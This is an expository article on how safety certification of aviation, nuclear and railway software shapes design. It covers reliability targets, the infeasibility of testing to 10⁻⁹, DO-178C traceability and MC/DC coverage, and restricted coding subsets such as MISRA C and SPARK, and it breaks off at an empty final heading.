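# How safety certification restricts the design of critical software, and whether the approach suits machine learning

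## What certification has to establish, and why testing alone cannot

Safety certification is a public authority's formal finding that a system, such as an aircraft, a nuclear reactor or railway signalling, meets the rules for entering service. Computers now move the control surfaces of airliners, shut reactors down when a measurement leaves its safe range, and keep two trains off the same stretch of track, so certification has to cover software as well as hardware.

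Meeting the rules takes so much evidence that engineers in these industries favour small, fixed programs whose behaviour a reviewer can predict from the text, and avoid many techniques that other programmers use routinely. Machine learning produces software by fitting a large set of numbers to examples. The result is seldom small, and a reviewer can hardly ever predict its behaviour by reading it. Whether the older approach suits such software depends on why that approach developed as it did, and much of the reason is arithmetic about testing.

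### The rules and the bodies behind them

Verification is narrower than certification. It means showing, by test, review, analysis or proof, that a product meets its stated requirements. A program can pass verification and still be dangerous if those requirements are incomplete.

A means of compliance is a method, often an industry standard, that an authority accepts for showing that a product satisfies a legal requirement. The requirement itself can be short. The US rule on aircraft systems, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised in the Federal Register (2024), requires among other things that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and that no single failure cause one. The details are in guidance such as the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which offers "acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance and refers applicants to industry standards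 for the software. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* describes how the applicable regulations and any special conditions come first, and the applicant then proposes a means of compliance.

DO-178C is the software standard for aviation. RTCA, a US standards organisation, wrote it with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The standard sets objectives that a development team must show it has met. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency accept the standard and approve the aircraft.

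For nuclear plants, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 60880 covers software for Category A functions, such as shutting down the reactor, which have a principal role in keeping the plant safe. National regulators license the plants and add their own guidance. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2022), by the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, sets out positions shared by experts from regulators and their technical support organisations in nine countries.

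Europe's railways use EN 50716, which the standards body CENELEC published to replace EN 50128. The standard sets out how strongly it recommends each development technique at each level of risk. National safety authorities grant the authorisation, but for many trains the European Union Agency for Railways does so.

An applicant may in principle depart from any of these standards, but applicants usually follow them because doing so tells them in advance what the authority will accept. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software concedes that practices other than its common positions may sometimes be possible, but its members expect them to be hard to justify.

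### Assurance levels and reliability targets

An assurance level sets how much evidence software needs, based on the harm its failure could cause. Aviation uses design assurance levels (DAL) from A to E. The table pairs them with the severity classes and probabilities in the FAA guidance.

| Worst effect of a failure | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Usual software level |
|---|---|---|
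| Catastrophic: multiple fatalities, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, or a few serious or fatal injuries | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major: significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor: slight loss of safety margin | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | no requirement | E |

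The figure of one in a billion came from rough estimates made for Concorde in the 1960s, according to the FAA's historical account. The British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all accidents caused by systems. Checking every hazard against a shared ceiling proved impractical, so the authority assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA has kept the number because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable, but it denies that the number is an accident-rate goal. No calculated probability makes a design acceptable if a single failure can bring down the aircraft.

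The target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour leaves roughly a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An airliner has many critical systems, so allowing each a much higher failure rate would soon lead to accidents.

Industrial and railway standards use safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. For equipment in continuous use, SIL 4 corresponds to a dangerous failure rate between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour. A reactor trip system acts only when something goes wrong in the plant, so engineers state its target as a probability of failure on demand, for example one failure in 10,000 demands.

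These numbers fit hardware well, because components wear out, manufacturers have records of thousands of identical ones, and an analyst can combine the measured rates. Software does not wear out. A fault is there from the first day and causes a failure only when particular inputs arrive. The outside world supplies those inputs in an unpredictable order, so even a deterministic program with a fault will fail at unpredictable moments. It therefore still makes sense to speak of a failure rate for software, but the rate is hard to measure.

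### How long a test would have to run

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). A tester who wants 99% confidence that the true rate is below r must run the test for so long that a system failing at rate r would have had only a 1% chance of getting through:

e^(−rt) = 0.01, so t = ln(100)/r ≈ 4.6/r

For r = 10⁻⁹, the required test time is 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years for a single unit. A thousand units running in parallel would need 525 years. Accepting 95% confidence only reduces the factor of 4.6 to 3. These figures also assume that no failures occur during the test. If one does, the engineers repair the program, and the repaired program is a new one with no test record of its own.

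For a system that acts on demand, testers count trials instead of hours. To show that the probability of failure is at most 10⁻⁴ per demand, they need (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ = 0.01, which gives n of about 46,000 failure-free demands. A test rig that simulates one plant emergency per minute would finish in about a month, and one that needs an hour for each would take a little over five years. Testing can therefore support a modest claim for a shutdown system, but at 10⁻⁹ per demand even the faster rig would have to run for nearly 9,000 years.

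In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion by a slightly different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They assumed a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. They calculated that the expected wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000.

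Statistical models can project how a program's failure rate will fall as programmers find and remove faults, but reaching the target can still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six experimental programs and assumed, generously, that the trend would hold all the way down to the target. Finding just the last fault that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The times are so long because faults that cause frequent failures are found early, leaving those that rarely cause one. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, the time already spent on testing rose from 22 times the estimated mean time to failure after 40 failures to 70 times after 130. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years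 of running.

Combining several separately written versions of a program and letting them vote does not overcome the limits of testing either. Their small failure probabilities multiply only if the versions fail independently, and testing cannot establish independence at this level. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If the true rate of joint failure were a thousand times higher, a century of testing would still most likely reveal no joint failures.

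Bridges and aircraft wings avoid this problem because their behaviour is continuous. A wing that survives one and a half times the greatest load expected in service will survive smaller loads too. Software has no such margin, because changing one digit of the input can make a program follow a path it has never taken. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a British study group on nuclear safety, treats this discontinuity as the main difference between computers and conventional engineering. It calls the reliability that anyone can demonstrate for software "quite modest".

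### What has to fill the gap

Littlewood and Strigini use a Bayesian argument, in which an observer revises an initial belief about the failure rate as evidence comes in. An observer who starts from ignorance and sees t hours of operation without failure should give the system a probability of t/(t + s) of surviving another s hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is therefore 50%. To conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the median time to failure is a million hours, an observer must more or less believe that figure before the test begins. Testing of a feasible length can support such a strong belief, but the belief must rest mainly on other grounds.

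Later work has made this more exact and somewhat more hopeful. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that good development practices such as careful specification, review and proof aim to leave no faults. These practices are therefore evidence about the probability that a program is perfect, but they provide little evidence about whether an imperfect one fails at 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁸ per hour. Conservative Bayesian inference builds on this idea. The assessor commits to a probability θ that the program is free of dangerous faults, and makes the most pessimistic assumption possible about the failure rate if it is not.

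The mathematics is short. Let y be the chance that a faulty version would survive t hours. After t clean hours, the probability of a failure in the next t hours is

(1 − θ) y (1 − y) / (θ + (1 − θ) y)

and the assessor takes whichever y makes this largest. With θ = 0.5 the worst case is about 17%, and with θ = 0.9 it is 2.6%, against 50% for the observer who began in ignorance. With θ = 0.9, moreover, the chance that the program ever fails, however long it runs, cannot exceed 10%. That happens to be about the chance that a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows over the life of a large fleet. A 90% belief in perfection, if somebody could justify it, would do much of the work that half a million years of testing cannot.

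The justification can only come from how people designed and built the software, and from how thoroughly others could check it. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software therefore asks for evidence about the product, the quality of the development process and the competence of the staff. The FAA accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems. For complex ones, where testing every state is impossible or impractical, it relies on "development assurance", which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation.

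### Two ways of limiting a design

When confidence in a system depends on checking it, a design that is hard to check is a safety problem even if it works perfectly. Littlewood and colleagues recommend that designers consider the safety demonstration from the earliest stages, avoid unnecessary complexity and isolate the most critical functions from everything else. *Design for Validation*, an engineering paper, says systems should be designed around the ability to validate them rigorously. It also quotes the British aviation authority's head of avionics admitting that his organisation could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, an aircraft it had certified.

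The rules limit designs in two ways. Some prohibit or discourage a feature by name, while others require evidence that is hard or impossible to produce if the program uses that feature. Recursion, in which a procedure calls itself, can be restricted in both ways. A coding standard may ban it. Without a ban, a team may still have to show the most memory the program can use and the longest it can take to run, which is impossible if the team cannot bound the depth of the recursion.

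When technology changes, a ban may keep a useful feature out for reasons that no longer hold, until a committee deletes it at the standard's next revision. A requirement for evidence excludes a feature only until somebody invents a way to produce that evidence, and the text of the standard does not have to change. Such a requirement is also easy to overlook, since an engineer may search the standard for the feature and find no mention of it.

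### Does a good process mean a low failure rate?

However, following a good process does not make a program reliable to any stated degree. Suppose a development method has met its reliability goal in all of n past projects. Assuming no prior knowledge of the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Even this example is optimistic, because few methods have ten confirmed successes at such levels of reliability. In their 2011 article, they call it astonishing that users of IEC 61508, the general industrial standard behind the SIL scheme, still could not agree on what dependability they could claim for software built to a given SIL. They also complain that nobody collects the data that would settle the question, such as how often a "proved"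 property turns out to be false.

Defenders of the standards reply that the levels are degrees of rigour, not failure probabilities. DO-178C attaches no failure rate to a software level, and the FAA ties the rigour of development to the severity of the possible harm, using probabilities only for "statistically controllable" causes. DASA, Australia's defence aviation regulator, goes further, holding that software risk has no likelihood at all because the same inputs always produce the same failure. IEC 61508 is less consistent. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 but also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

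The reply refutes the charge that the standards promise a number they cannot deliver. DASA's version of the reply seems too strong, because the inputs arrive unpredictably even if the program always responds to them in the same way. Rigour is also worthwhile only if it makes dangerous failures rarer, which is a claim about probability even if no one gives a figure. When the authority certifies level A software, it confirms that the developers did the work that experts consider proportionate to a catastrophic failure.

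People outside aviation sometimes overestimate what certification has established. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, cites the 10⁻⁹ requirement as proof that verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds are possible for highly complex systems. The example is fair for the hardware in those systems, but no test before entry into service could have verified the figure for the software.

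## Tracing code to requirements and measuring test coverage in aircraft software

RTCA and EUROCAE completed DO-178C, the aviation software standard, in 2011 as an update to DO-178B from 1992. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, an applicant who uses the standard should satisfy every objective for the software's assigned level. The standard also describes activities for meeting each objective, but Holloway and Graydon (2018) point out in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, that these are only suggestions and that a team may substitute others if the authority agrees.

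### From system requirements to object code

Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wing that reduce lift after touchdown, so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. Extending them in flight could cause a crash. Suppose the rule for one aircraft allows them to extend only when the crew has armed them and at least one of the two main landing gears is carrying weight.

Engineers write that rule as a system requirement before DO-178C comes into play. A separate safety assessment sets the software's level, here presumably A.

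The software team turns the rule into high-level requirements, which state what the program must do, including which signals it reads, how quickly it commands the panels, and how it responds if a sensor fails. Reviewers check that these requirements are accurate and consistent, comply with the system requirements, and trace back to them. At level C and above, they also check that each requirement can be verified and that the algorithms are accurate. Levels B and A add a check that the requirements suit the computer that will run the program.

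At levels A to C, the team then writes low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to code from. Reviewers compare these with the high-level requirements, and later compare the source code with the low-level requirements. A compiler translates the source code into object code, the instructions that the processor executes. Testers check the object code against the high-level requirements at levels A to D, and also against the low-level requirements at levels A to C, using both normal and abnormal inputs.

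Traceability links all these products in both directions. An engineer can start from the spoiler rule and find the code that implements it and the tests that check it, or start from a line of code and find the requirement it implements. Programmers sometimes add a requirement that doesn't come from a higher-level one, such as ignoring a wheel sensor whose reading is too old. They record it as a derived requirement and send it to the safety assessors, who consider whether it creates a new hazard.

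These totals come from *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools. The last column shows the objectives that need independence, which Ansys' *What is DO-178C* defines as checking by someone who did not produce the item.

| Software level | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 33 |
| B | 69 | 21 |
| C | 62 | 8 |
| D | 26 | 5 |

The differences between levels C and B fit Holloway and Graydon's account. They list seven objectives that level B adds to level C: three on compatibility with the target computer, three on verifiability and one on test coverage. They also list 13 more independent checks at level B, matching the rise from 8 to 21. Level A adds one more objective on test coverage and one on object code that can't be traced to source code. The step from D to C is by far the largest, and it introduces low-level requirements and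 source code reviews.

### Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise

Testers derive their tests from the requirements and confirm that every requirement has at least one. They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program's structure those tests exercised. In the spoiler program, let A mean that the crew has armed the spoilers, B that the left gear carries weight, and C that the right gear does. The code is:

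if A and (B or C) then extend the spoilers

A, B and C are conditions, and the whole expression is a decision.

Levels A to C require statement coverage, meaning that every statement runs at least once. One test is enough here, with A (armed) and B (left gear loaded) true and C (right gear loaded) false, or TTF for short. That test would also pass if the programmer had typed "A or (B or C)".

Levels A and B also require decision coverage, which means the tests must make every decision come out both true and false. TTF and FTF achieve this. However, both tests would still pass if the programmer had forgotten the landing gear and written "if A", which would extend the spoilers as soon as the crew armed them in flight.

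Level A alone requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision by itself. Four tests suffice:

| Test (A, B, C) | Do the spoilers extend? |
|---|---|
| TTF | Yes |
| FTF | No |
| TFF | No |
| TFT | Yes |

Tests TTF and FTF differ only in the value of A, and they produce different outcomes. TTF and TFF show the effect of B in the same way, and TFF and TFT show the effect of C. The program that omitted the landing gear condition now fails the TFF test.

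A decision with n separate inputs needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. The difference is small for three inputs but grows quickly. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) reproduces counts from five level A avionics units of the mid-1990s. Of about 20,000 logical expressions, 81% had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 inputs would take almost 22 years, while the MC/DC minimum of 37 tests would take less than half a second.

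The smaller set misses some mistakes. For example, the four spoiler tests would not reveal that a programmer had replaced "or" with "exclusive or", which is true only when exactly one of B and C is true. The program would pass all four tests but keep the spoilers shut whenever both gears were on the ground, as they are after every normal landing. Only TTT would reveal the mistake. A tester working from the requirement would surely include a landing on both gears, which is one reason to write the tests from the requirements first and measure their coverage afterwards.

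### How the evidence limits the design

DO-178C prohibits no programming language and no type of algorithm. It limits designs almost entirely through the evidence it requires.

When the tests leave some code unexecuted, the team has to find out why. Hayhurst and colleagues list the possible causes given in the standard: a weak test, an inadequate requirement, dead code that serves no purpose, or deactivated code, such as an option for a different aircraft model. Writing a test from the code just to make the line run is not an acceptable fix, because the test would then be checking the code against its own behaviour. The team must test an existing requirement better, write the missing requirement, or remove the code. It may keep deactivated code if it can show that the code will not run by accident.

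General-purpose code takes extra work under this rule. If a program uses five functions from a library of a hundred, the other ninety-five don't trace to any requirement, so the team must remove them or justify keeping them.

The way a programmer writes a decision also affects whether testers can show modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). "(A and B) or (A and C)" is logically the same as "A and (B or C)", but the standard counts each appearance of A as a separate condition. The strictest method of showing MC/DC would require testers to change the first A while holding the second fixed, which is impossible. Hayhurst and colleagues report that authorities often accepted only this method. They recommend an alternative, masking MC/DC, which lets a second condition change if an analyst can show from the logic of the expression that this change could not have affected the outcome.

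A programmer can also split the decision by first computing X as "B or C" and then testing "A and X". Three tests, TTF, FFT and TFF, now provide MC/DC for each line, one fewer than before. But if the programmer had left out C, the program would still pass all three unless the testers also checked the value of X. A rule that favors simple decisions can therefore weaken the tests without simplifying the logic.

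A compiler can turn one source statement into many instructions, including some that correspond to nothing the programmer wrote. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate by Boris Beizer, an authority on software testing, that tests reaching every source statement of a logic-heavy program might reach 75% or less of its object code. At level A, the team must separately verify any object code it cannot trace to the source, so it has a reason to prefer simple constructs and to be wary of compilers that rearrange code to make it faster.

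### Supplements for newer techniques

RTCA published three supplements with DO-178C, on models (DO-331), object orientation (DO-332) and formal methods (DO-333). According to AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a supplement can add to the core standard's objectives or replace some of them.

DO-331 covers development in which engineers draw a model of the software, such as a diagram of a control law, and often generate code from it. A team may use simulation for some checks that reviewers would otherwise make by reading, but it must then show that the simulation cases, procedures and results are correct. Some of the checking therefore moves from the requirements to the simulation.

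In object-oriented programs, one type of object can substitute for another, so a single call in the source code may run different procedures depending on the object's type. This makes it harder to trace the code and measure its coverage. DO-332 therefore calls for evidence that a substitute behaves as the original would.

DO-333 allows engineers to replace some reviews and tests with formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that the software has a stated property. Unlike a test, which covers one input, a proof can cover every possible input, but it cannot show that the engineers chose the right property to prove.

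The supplements made these techniques easier to use without rewriting the core objectives, because they settled what evidence an authority would accept.

A faulty code generator can insert an error into the software, and a faulty test tool can miss one. A team that relies on a tool's output without checking it must therefore qualify the tool by producing evidence about the tool itself, and DO-330 sets out how. Many coverage tools change the program they measure by inserting probes, so testers usually run the same tests with and without the probes and compare the results. Some tools can follow only a limited number of conditions in a decision, and may ignore a decision that exceeds the limit.

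Tool qualification applies to a particular version and use. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) summarises the rules for reuse. A team can reuse an unchanged tool in an unchanged environment without further work. If the environment changes, the team must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool changes, the team must analyse the change and requalify what it affects. Projects therefore have a good reason to keep an old version of a tool long after a better one is available.

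### Does coverage find faults?

MC/DC has never been popular with the people who have to achieve it. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* describes an industry survey in which many developers called it difficult and its cost exorbitant. Critics also argued that it found few errors that requirements-based tests would miss. Companies seldom publish their test results, so there was little public data to support either side.

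In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) tested the attitude control software of HETE-2, a scientific satellite built at MIT. The software was about 6,000 lines of C, and a failure could have caused the loss of the satellite. They first wrote tests from the specification alone, then measured MC/DC with commercial tools and added tests to fill the gaps.

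The gaps were mostly in code for handling errors, and the search found faults. An earlier version of the program had recorded the state of the solar paddles as 0 or 1, and a later version used four bits, one for each paddle. Several places in the code still compared the value with 1, so with all four paddles open the program used the wrong figures for the satellite's inertia. The effect was too small for the first tests to reveal. In another case, a bad magnetometer reading caused the program to use an uninitialized pointer and crash.

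Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. Dupuy and Leveson conclude that a weaker measure would not have been enough, but their evidence is thin. They describe one problem that only MC/DC exposed, and concede that it would have caused no damage. Decision coverage could also have found the paddle fault, although they attribute this to the operator in the expression. Only 11% of the decisions had more than one condition, and for the rest, MC/DC and decision coverage are identical. The study provides good evidence for measuring coverage, but much weaker evidence for the step from level B to level A. It also covers only one project, as they acknowledge.

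They also noticed a disadvantage of simple decisions. The programmers had replaced compound conditions with chains of nested "if" statements, which made MC/DC easy to achieve but the logic harder to follow. One of the errors found in the first round of tests was in such a chain.

Poor tests can achieve high coverage, so the percentage does not measure how many faults remain. Suppose a program must check whether a value is at most 5,000. Hayhurst and colleagues show that the inputs −30,000 and 30,000 achieve full MC/DC, yet a program that mistakenly used 500 as the limit would pass both tests. They recommend testing just below, at and just above the limit, which MC/DC does not require.

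Defenders of the rule reply that it has a different purpose. Hayhurst and colleagues quote the official explanation, from a companion document to the standard, that coverage analysis shows how thoroughly the requirements-based tests exercised the code and helps reveal unintended functions. In their best example, the requirement is "A and (B xor C)", where xor is the exclusive "or", but the programmer types "B and (B xor C)" by mistake. Four reasonable tests all give the expected results. Coverage analysis then shows that the tests have not fully exercised the xor, and an engineer who returns to the requirement to write the missing test finds the wrong letter.

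The HETE-2 satellite software supports this reply. It contained checks on the bus voltage and on clock errors that were missing from the specification, so no test written from the specification could have exercised them. Coverage analysis exposed the omission. But any structural coverage measure can expose code that the tests never run. To justify the extra cost of MC/DC, its defenders would need to show how often it finds serious gaps that decision coverage misses, and HETE-2 had too few compound decisions to settle that.

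### The argument the standard leaves out

DO-178C lists what a team must show, but it rarely explains why this should be enough. Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the reasoning as an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. At level D, the main argument is that the high-level requirements correctly refine the system requirements and that the object code correctly implements the high-level requirements. They put most of what the higher levels add, including low-level requirements and MC/DC, into a second argument about how much confidence to place in the first.

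For many objectives, Holloway and Graydon could find no stated reason why the set of checks was sufficient, so they wrote only that it was, since guessing at the reason would have started an argument. When the committee behind DO-178C tried to write a full rationale, its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed but disagreed, sometimes intensely, about why. They agreed even less on why an objective should start to apply at one level rather than another. Holloway and Graydon suspect that these disagreements help explain why applicants report different treatment from different assessors.

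Holloway and Graydon also found that the standard supports safety only indirectly. Its objectives are meant to make the software correct, while other engineers, in a separate safety assessment, must ensure that the requirements include everything needed for safety. If the system requirement for the spoilers had omitted the landing gear, a team could meet all 71 objectives and still deliver software with the same omission. No objective requires the team to show that the high-level or low-level requirements are complete. This division of labour has worked in aviation, but Holloway and Graydon warn that it would work badly in fields where programmers write their own requirements.

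Dissatisfaction with how detailed the current standards are has led the authorities to consider alternatives. EASA and FAA's *Criteria for accepting alternative standards…* (2023) mentions anecdotal complaints that the standards are inflexible, prescriptive and burdensome. It gives twenty criteria for judging whether another standard could be used instead, but excludes machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-356* (2026) invited comments until August 2026 on a draft for drones, small rotorcraft and other lower-risk uses. The draft sets minimum expectations and leaves the detailed methods to the developer.

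The most ambitious alternative is the Overarching Properties, which a group of specialists convened by the FAA first presented in 2016 and published in 2019. Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* lists the three properties that a product should have. Intent means that the written description of the intended behaviour correctly and completely captures what the stakeholders want, including needs identified in the safety assessment and regulations. Correctness means that the product behaves as described under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect.

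Intent includes completeness, which no DO-178C objective covers. Innocuity addresses the same concern as the search for code without a requirement, but doesn't prescribe a method. A team with ninety-five unused library functions could try to argue that the functions are harmless, without tracing each one to a requirement.

The flexibility makes the assessor's job harder. The working group first tried to write fixed criteria for deciding whether a product has the properties, but gave up after trial projects in 2018 exposed the criteria's shortcomings. In 2022 it instead published guidance on constructing and assessing arguments. Applicants now have to state the reasons that DO-178C leaves out, which is an improvement. But assessors must judge those reasons case by case, and they may well disagree, as the committee did.

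Daw and Holloway cite more than a dozen case studies, including an engine controller, a code generator and several neural networks, as proof that the properties are practical. The properties are not yet an accepted route to certification. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) applied them to a hypothetical neural network in FAA-sponsored work, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. In July 2026 they wrote that the FAA and NASA were still considering the properties as a foundation for an alternative means of compliance for software that the existing standards cannot assure.

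## Programming languages cut down so that tools can check them

DO-178C lets a development team choose its programming language, but at levels A to C the team must write and follow a coding standard. Most such standards define a language subset, which leaves out the features that are hard to analyse. Much of the analysis is static, meaning a tool examines the program text without running it. Like formal proof, static analysis can establish a property for every possible input, as long as programmers avoid constructions that the tool cannot analyse.

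### What each restriction makes checkable

A function uses memory from a region called the stack when it starts and frees it when it finishes. In a program without recursion, a tool can trace every possible chain of calls and find the one that needs the most stack. With recursion, chains of calls may have no maximum length, so the program could run out of stack in flight even after passing every test on the ground.

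Programs can also request memory from another region, the heap, while they run. A request can fail because the heap is full, or because the free space is in pieces that are each too small. Whether a request fails depends on the whole history of earlier requests, so many coding standards ban heap allocation after start-up. *The Power of 10* (Holzmann, 2006), a set of rules from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives two more reasons for the ban: allocation can take an unpredictable amount of time, and programmers often forget to release memory or keep using it after releasing it. If a program uses neither recursion nor heap allocation, a tool can prove that the program always stays within its memory.

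Holzmann requires every loop to have an upper limit on its repetitions that a tool can easily prove from the source code. The tool can then show that the function finishes, and engineers can calculate the longest time it might take. If a loop is meant to run forever, as in a scheduler, the tool must instead be able to show that it never ends.

A pointer is a variable that holds the address of another piece of data. Two pointers may hold the same address, so changing the data through one also changes what another part of the program reads through the other. A tool that cannot rule this out must allow for almost any statement having changed almost any value. If a call uses a pointer to a function, the tool may be unable to determine which function will run, so it may fail to show that the program has no recursion. Some tools cannot handle pointers at all. Andy German of the British defence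 company QinetiQ noted in CrossTalk (2003), a US defence software journal, that engineers would have to remove every pointer from a C program before analysing it with MALPAS, one of the main tools on UK military projects.

The C standard also leaves some operations undefined, so a compiler may translate them in any way. AdaCore gives the example of multiplying 65,535 by itself. The product, about 4.3 billion, is too large for a signed 32-bit number. The compiler may assume that this never happens and remove a later check that the product is not too large. *Language subsetting in an industrial context* (Hatton, 2005) gives another example, the statement a[i] = ++i, which both changes i and uses it, so the result depends on which the compiler does first. Hatton puts the frequency of such statements at about one in 7,000 lines of C. If a program contains undefined behaviour, a proof about its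 source code may not hold for the program that runs.

### One function before and after restriction

Suppose a programmer needs the total fuel in an aircraft's tanks. This version keeps each tank's reading in a record that points to the next record, and adds them up by recursion:

```c
int32_t total(const struct tank *t)
{
    if (t == NULL) { return 0; }
    return t->fuel + total(t->next);
}
```

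If a fault makes the last record point back to the first, the function will call itself until the stack runs out. Nothing in the text shows how many records there can be, so a tool cannot limit the stack, the running time or the total. A restricted version uses a fixed array and a loop:

```c
#define TANKS 8

int32_t total(const int16_t fuel[TANKS])
{
    int32_t sum = 0;
    for (int32_t i = 0; i < TANKS; i++) {
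        sum += fuel[i];
    }
    return sum;
}
```

The loop runs exactly eight times, and i is always between 0 and 7 when the program reads the array. Each reading is a 16-bit number with a magnitude of at most 32,768, so the sum's magnitude cannot exceed 262,144, well below the 32-bit limit of about 2.1 billion. A tool can therefore prove that the function finishes, uses a fixed amount of stack, never reads outside the array and never overflows, whatever the readings are. The tool must also check that every caller supplies an array of at least eight readings, because C does not enforce the array size given in the function's heading.

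The disadvantage is that adding a ninth tank requires changing the program. A team that needs the linked records can instead count the steps and return an error if the count passes a limit, as Holzmann suggests.

### The main rule sets

MISRA C is the best-known subset of C. It began when Ford and Land Rover discovered that they were each writing guidelines for C in cars, according to MISRA's *Frequently asked questions*. The first edition appeared in 1998, and the current edition, MISRA C:2025, appeared in March 2025. *MISRA C:2023 enforcement*, a summary by the tool vendor Klocwork, lists 221 rules in the previous edition, including 21 that static tools cannot enforce. The 2025 edition mostly refines the 2023 one, though LDRA, another tool vendor, counts 79 changes.

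One MISRA rule forbids undefined behaviour, but no tool can always determine whether a program contains any. As AdaCore explains, a checker for such a rule must either miss some violations or risk false alarms. Many of the other rules steer programmers towards code that is easier for tools to check.

Teams may break most MISRA rules if they justify it. MISRA (2020) describes the written records and permits for these deviations. *A Rationale-Based Classification* (2021) sorts the guidelines by the reason for each, to help teams decide when to deviate.

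Holzmann thought most coding standards were too long for programmers to remember and too vague for tools to check, so he limited himself to ten rules. Besides the restrictions above, he asks for functions of no more than about 60 lines, with an average of at least two assertions (checks for conditions that should never occur) per function. The code must also pass a static analyser without warnings. Even if a warning is false, the programmer should rewrite the code until the analyser can check it correctly.

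Lockheed Martin's 2005 C++ rules for the Joint Strike Fighter ban recursion and heap allocation after start-up. They also ban exceptions, a mechanism for leaving a function abruptly when something goes wrong, because tool support was not yet adequate. The railway standard goes beyond individual features and grades whole languages.

SPARK is a subset of Ada, a language designed for the US Department of Defense. Programmers add annotations that state what each procedure may read and change, and what must be true when it starts and when it finishes. The tools first check that the program never reads a variable before giving it a value, and that each result depends only on the inputs listed. Then they generate a logical statement for every operation that could fail while the program runs, such as dividing by a number that might be zero. In the fuel example, one statement would be that i lies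 between 0 and 7 whenever the program reads the array. An automatic prover handles most of these statements, and engineers work through the rest with an interactive one. If all are true, the program has no run-time errors of those kinds. Proving that it also meets its specification takes more annotations and work.

### Do restricted languages have fewer errors?

German reported what static analysis had found in British military avionics, including flight controls, engine controls and anti-icing systems. The programs ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines, and many had already been tested extensively. The analysts counted anything they judged to be wrong with the code as an anomaly, and only about 1% of the anomalies had safety implications.

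| Language | Average anomalies per 1,000 lines | Best result, from automatically generated code |
|---|---|---|
| C | 26 to 167 | 12.5 |
| Pascal | 50 | not given |
| Ada | 25 | 4.8 |
| SPARK | 4 | not given |

Static analysis found about a sixth as many anomalies in SPARK code as in Ada code, and between a sixth and a fortieth as many as in C code. The best C average was almost the same as Ada's. German concluded that C should be avoided, but different teams wrote these systems for different purposes, and he does not say how many programs each average covers. SPARK programmers also normally run a static analyser before they deliver their code, which gives SPARK an advantage in this comparison.

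The most quoted case is the C-130J, a military transport aircraft. Lockheed used SPARK for the important parts of its central flight programs, about 200,000 lines. After certification, another company analysed all the aircraft's software. *SPARK*, a brochure from Praxis Critical Systems, which sold the tools, reports that the SPARK code had a tenth of the residual error rate of the Ada code, which had a tenth of the rate of the C code. The implied hundredfold difference between SPARK and C is larger than any in German's averages, though his figures cover many systems. The analysts also found significant safety-critical errors in code already certified at level A.

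German and Praxis both report no significant difference between level A and level B code. The main extra test requirement at level A is MC/DC, so this finding adds to the doubts about MC/DC's value. It is not conclusive, because static analysis and coverage testing may find different kinds of mistake.

### Can coding rules add faults?

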